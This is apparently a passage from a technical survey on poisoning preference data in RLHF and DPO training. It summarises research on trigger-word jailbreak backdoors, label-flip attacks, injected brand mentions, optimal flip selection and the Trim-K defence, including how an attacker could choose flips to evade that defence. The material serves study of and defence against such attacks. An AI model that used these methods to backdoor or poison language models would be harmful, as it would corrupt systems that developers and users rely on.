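Chen and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about Plan2Cleanse. The backdoors that rarely respond to their triggers are harder to find, but they were not designed to mislead the search. Chen and colleagues concede that the search may miss rare triggers. It works best when part of a trigger already lowers the agent's reward, because the drop guides the search towards the rest. An attacker could make a miss more likely by building a backdoor that requires a long, exact sequence of moves and has no effect until the last one, which would remove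 this guidance. Plan2Cleanse intervenes only when it recognises a trigger, so an attacker who hides the trigger from the search also disables the protection.

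## Poisoned human preferences in language model training

Developers who use RLHF base rewards on people's comparisons between a language model's answers. A simulator can supply rewards for a game or a walking robot, but it can't score an answer to a question about medicine or politics.

### From comparisons to a trained model

The developer usually starts by fine-tuning the language model on example answers. The next step is to train a reward model, a separate network that gives each answer a score. Most developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, which links scores to preferences:

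P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If 80% of people prefer A, the score gap r_A − r_B that fits is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Training adjusts the reward model so that its score gaps fit the comparisons as closely as possible.

The language model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and an RL algorithm such as PPO updates the language model to raise the scores. A penalty keeps the language model close to its fine-tuned version, because otherwise its output tends to collapse into nonsense. A reward model trained on poisoned comparisons gives false rewards throughout this stage, so the attacker never has to alter a reward directly.

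Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same comparisons without a separate reward model or an RL loop. It treats β · log(π/π_ref) as an answer's score, where π is the probability that the model being trained gives the answer, π_ref is the probability that the original model gives it, and β sets how closely training stays to the original. Suppose β is 1 and the original model is equally likely to write A or B. If A scores 1.39 higher than B, the trained model is four times as likely to write A as B.

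### Random flips and chosen flips

If someone flips 10% of the labels at random, the share that favours A falls from 80% to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. The inferred gap falls from 1.39 to 1.05, so A still scores higher. Random flips shrink every gap, but on average they don't reverse any unless they affect more than half the labels. A developer who knows the flip rate can recover the original 80% by calculating (0.74 − 0.10) / 0.80.

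Flips chosen by an attacker do more harm than random ones, partly because some random flips cancel each other out. Of ten random flips in a hundred labels, about eight count against A and two count in its favour. An attacker who flips ten labels that all favour A reduces its share to 70% and the gap to 0.85.

The attacker can also concentrate the flips on a few topics. Suppose a dataset has 100 comparisons on each of ten topics, and 80% of the labels on every topic favour the safer answer. Flipping 31 of those labels on one topic cuts that share to 49%, which reverses the preference. An attacker who can flip 100 labels, or 10% of the dataset, can therefore reverse the preference on three topics and leave the other seven untouched.

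Correcting for random noise can then strengthen the false preference. If the attacker flips 60 labels on one topic, only 20% of that topic's labels favour the safer answer, and the gap becomes −1.39. Correcting for 10% random flips lowers the 20% to 12.5% and moves the gap to −1.95.

### The first poisoning studies

The first experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used models of at most 13 billion parameters, so their poisoning rates are mainly of historical interest.

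In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied a dishonest annotator who writes harmful prompts ending in a secret trigger word and marks the more harmful answer as better. The annotator aims to produce a model that refuses harmful requests unless the trigger is present. They simulated this attack by altering a public dataset of harmlessness comparisons.

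The reward model was easy to poison. With 0.5% of the comparisons altered, about 212, the smaller reward model preferred the safer answer only 42.5% of the time when the trigger was present, compared with 73% for a clean model. Its accuracy without the trigger did not fall.

The backdoor was much harder to pass on to the language model. After PPO, it appeared only when the attacker had poisoned at least 5% of the comparisons, or 3% if the attack targeted a single topic or PPO ran for two passes over the data instead of one. Rando and Tramèr point out that the attacker can't choose what the language model writes during RL. A reward model that favours harmful answers has little effect if the language model rarely writes one. TrojDRL had a similar problem with agents that rarely tried the target action.

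*RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who can only flip preference labels and wants the model to give longer answers, which take more computation to produce. Its method, RankPoison, starts with the comparisons in which people preferred the shorter answer. It keeps those where a clean reward model scores the two answers about equally, so that flipping them does little damage to safety training, and then flips the ones with the largest difference in length.

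| Labels flipped | Average length (tokens) | Longer than the clean model's answer | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1 | – | 7.4% |
| 5%, random candidates | 73.5 | 57.1% | 13.7% |
| 5%, RankPoison | 85.6 | 73.1% | 9.9% |

RankPoison lengthened the answers more than the random flips did and caused less of the harm a developer might notice. The random flips were already partly targeted, because they too came only from comparisons where the shorter answer had won. The table therefore probably understates the advantage of choosing flips carefully.

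The attack's effect also depends on which comparisons the attacker poisons. Rando and Tramèr tried poisoning only those with the largest difference in harmfulness between the two responses. At a poisoning rate of 3%, this lowered the reward model's accuracy with the trigger from 38% to 29%, but at 0.5% it worked less well than random selection.

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added new comparisons instead of changing existing ones. Their attacker wants the model to mention a chosen name, such as Coca Cola or Pfizer, favourably or unfavourably. Most of the added comparisons rank an answer with the desired mention above an ordinary one. The attacker also adds answers with the desired mention to the fine-tuning examples.

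The developer in this study uses best-of-N training instead of PPO. The language model writes 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best one, and the language model trains on the chosen answers. The reward model therefore has more poisoned answers to choose from in each new round. After three rounds, the attack had succeeded in 18 of 24 cases. In ten of the twelve cases with a favourable target, the language model made the desired mention in at least 95% of its answers. Unfavourable mentions were harder to teach, and in five cases they appeared in no more than 3% of answers.

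People would soon notice a model that praises Coca Cola in nearly every answer, and Baumgärtner and colleagues acknowledge that the attack can be too aggressive. The poisoning was hard to detect in the reward model itself, because its accuracy on ordinary comparisons did not change.

They suggest taking the reward model's data and the fine-tuning examples from different sources. As a partial test, they used a clean reward model to choose among the poisoned language model's answers. It selected few answers with the attacker's desired mention until most of the available answers contained one. An attacker who expected this defence could try to poison both sources.

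### Why the poisoning rates differ

| Study | Intended behaviour | Share of comparisons | What the figure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Harmful answers to any prompt with the trigger | 5% | Lowest rate tested that worked after one pass of PPO |
| Wang and colleagues | Longer answers | 5% | A rate fixed in advance |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues, larger dataset | Mentions of a chosen name | 1% | A rate fixed in advance |
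| Baumgärtner and colleagues, smaller dataset | Mentions of a chosen name | 4.6% | A rate fixed in advance |

Only the first figure comes from a search for the lowest rate that works. The 1% figure also leaves out part of the poison. In that dataset, 2,000 poisoned answers made up 5.1% of the fine-tuning examples, because the developer used only one answer per prompt at that stage.

The goals also differ in difficulty. Thousands of honest comparisons teach a model to refuse harmful requests, but few if any teach it not to mention Coca Cola. In the larger dataset, a clean reward model already preferred the poisoned answers to the original favourites about 65% of the time, so the attacker had less to teach. This preference may be because a language model wrote the poisoned answers, while the originals came from Reddit.

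*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) defines an attack's efficiency as the relation between the amount of poisoned data and its effect, and its persistence as how well it survives further training and other changes. Rando and Tramèr's attack was efficient against the reward model at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, but at that rate it did not persist through PPO.

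Later work has focused on how the attacker chooses which data to poison. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024) studies label flips against DPO, with and without a trigger, and uses a model trained on clean data to pick the most effective flips. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) shows that an attacker who already has a poisoned dataset can sometimes produce the same reward model with fewer flips, so published poisoning rates may be higher than necessary.

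Adding comparisons seems to take more effort in theory. Yang and colleagues report that *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) shows that the number of added comparisons must grow in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

The attacker may also control the training service. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes a platform that finds comparisons on a chosen topic and flips their labels before training the reward model. Like the malicious rollout buffer, the platform could corrupt a clean dataset, so using separate data sources would not help. Training on automatically checked answers, such as solutions to mathematics problems, is vulnerable too. In *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026), Guo, Shi and colleagues planted a backdoor in a model trained this way, using less than 2% poisoned data.

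### Finding the right labels to flip

In May 2026, Yang and colleagues published a method for choosing which preference labels to flip to push DPO towards a target policy. They study log-linear policies, in which an answer's probability depends on a weighted sum of fixed features and training changes only the weights.

The method relies on the gradient, which determines how each training step changes the weights. Training converges where the gradients of all the comparisons sum to zero. For one comparison, let v be the preferred answer's features minus the rejected answer's, let z be the current gap between their scores, and let σ(z) be 1/(1 + e^−z).

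- Gradient with the true label: −β · (1 − σ(z)) · v
- Gradient with the flipped label: β · σ(z) · v
- Difference: β · v

The difference doesn't depend on z, so a flip has the same effect at every point in training, and the attacker can calculate that effect in advance.

For example, suppose an attacker wants the model to be indifferent between the two answers on the topic with 80 labels for the safer answer and 20 against. Suppose also that β is 1 and a single feature separates the answers. At a gap of zero, each label for the safer answer contributes −0.5 to the gradient and each label against it contributes 0.5, for a total of −30. Flipping a label for the safer answer adds 1, so 30 flips bring the total to zero and training settles at indifference.

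With hundreds of features, each flip changes many weights, and the attacker has to find a set of flips whose effects add up to the required total. This problem is NP-hard in general. Yang and colleagues offer a slow lattice-based method for small datasets and a fast one, BMP-A, for larger datasets. BMP-A repeatedly picks the flip that aligns most closely with the remaining change, even if it points directly away from the target, so a more careful search might do more damage with the same budget.

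An attacker cannot reach some targets. Each flip changes the gradient by at most 2β, so the number of flips needed for an exact attack is at least the length of the clean gradient at the target divided by 2β. A defender can't simply calculate this lower bound, because it depends on the clean labels and the attacker's target.

In the tests on real comparisons, the researchers picked seven comparisons from a set of 50, a poisoning rate of 14%, and defined the target as the result of flipping them. Both methods found all seven flips, the fast one in about 0.0001 seconds and the slow one in 0.7 seconds. The trained policy ended up about 19 times as far from the clean policy as from the target. The tests show that the methods can recover a solution known to exist, but not how many flips an attacker would need for a target of their own choosing.

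### Removing the most influential comparisons

In October 2026, the same researchers published a defence in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026). They assume that an attacker can flip any K labels in the dataset, and that the defender knows K, or an upper limit on it, but has no clean labels to compare with.

The defence, Trim-K, gives each comparison an impact score equal to the length of β · v, which is how much flipping its label would change the gradient. It removes the K comparisons with the highest scores and trains on the rest. The attacker can't hide a comparison by flipping its label, because that reverses v without changing its length. Unlike most of the robust estimates discussed earlier, Trim-K doesn't take into account whether a label looks wrong.

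Suppose there are five comparisons with scores of 1.5, 1.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and K is 2. Without a defence, two flips can shift the average gradient by up to (1.5 + 1.2)/5, or 0.54. After trimming, they can shift it by at most (0.4 + 0.3)/3, or about 0.23. But trimming also discards the comparisons whose answers differ most, which may be the most informative.

A second version, Soft-Trim-K, gives high-scoring comparisons less weight instead of removing them. The researchers also tested both versions with a penalty for moving far from the original model.

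The guarantee for Trim-K limits how far its average gradient can be from that of ordinary DPO on clean data:

gradient error ≤ (S + Kδ)/N + Kδ/(N − K)

N is the number of comparisons, S is the sum of the K highest scores, and δ is the highest score that remains. The first term bounds the error from discarding data, and the second bounds the effect of the remaining flips. Dividing the sum of the two terms by a measure of the loss's curvature gives a bound on how far the final weights can move. This requires a log-linear policy, training that stays within a bounded region, and a K at least as large as the true number of flips.

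The guarantee covers every set of K flips, including one chosen by an attacker who knows the defence. Yang and colleagues say that their theorem does not rank the methods, so it does not show that trimming is better than ordinary DPO. For ordinary DPO, the same reasoning shows that the gradient error is at most S/N, which is never larger than the limit for Trim-K. In the example, the limits are 0.54 for ordinary DPO and 0.97 for Trim-K. Trimming helps if the discarded comparisons would have taught the model much the same as the rest, but the defender can't check this without clean labels.

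### How the defence performed

The main experiment used 160,000 comparisons from Reddit, with 30% of the labels flipped. The policy was log-linear and used 384 features from a small text-encoding network, so the researchers did not fine-tune a full language model. The table shows how far each policy's choices among 100 candidate answers were from those of a policy trained with ordinary DPO on clean data, with zero meaning no difference.

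| Method | No attack | Random flips | Highest-impact flips | Targeted flips (BMP-A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
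| Correction for random noise | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

The correction for random noise was the best defence against random flips but the worst against targeted ones, where it did nearly four times as much harm as ordinary DPO.

Trim-K did very well when the attacker flipped exactly the comparisons that it removes. Against the targeted attack it did worse than no defence, because it removed only 42% of the flipped comparisons. Adding the penalty reduced the difference to 0.118, but the penalty alone had already reduced it to 0.130. WDPO, an existing method for training on data that differ from what the model will later face, did slightly better still.

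The zeros in the "No attack" column are for a defender who knows there is no attack and sets K to zero. When the defender wrongly assumed that 30% of the labels were false, Trim-K ended up 0.018 from the clean policy.

The 30% poisoning rate is far above those in the earlier studies, and the researchers call it a severe stress test. They also tried lower rates on three datasets of 6,000 comparisons each. The next table uses a different measure, based on two candidate answers, so its values aren't comparable with those above.

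| Dataset | DPO, 5% flipped | Trim-K with penalty, 5% | DPO, 30% flipped | Trim-K with penalty, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.110 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.120 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.071 | 0.030 |

With 5% of the comparisons flipped, the defended policy ended up further from the clean one than the undefended policy did. The defence clearly helped only at 20% and above. The attack was also weak at 5%, where BMP-A achieved only about a third of the required change in the gradient. That result applies to an attacker who wants to reverse what the model learned from all the comparisons. A narrower goal might need far fewer flips, as it did in Rando and Tramèr's experiments.

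Choosing K is also difficult. With 20% of the labels flipped, Trim-K without the penalty generally did worse as the assumed K increased. The researchers chose K by comparing their policies with a policy trained on clean labels, which a real defender would not have.

In a small test with a neural network of eight hidden units, Trim-K alone again did worse than ordinary DPO against targeted flips, and Trim-K with the penalty did better. The guarantee doesn't cover this case, because the effect of a flip changes as the network learns.

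None of the attackers in these experiments took the defence into account. The researchers designed the targeted attack against ordinary DPO and used the same flipped labels to test every method. An attacker who knew the features and K could calculate the impact scores and avoid every comparison that Trim-K would remove. In the main experiment, Trim-K kept 112,000 comparisons, of which about 25% had flipped labels. An attacker who placed all 48,000 flips among the kept comparisons would raise that share to 43%. Each of these flips would have a lower impact score than the ones Trim-K removes, but the model would train on all of them.
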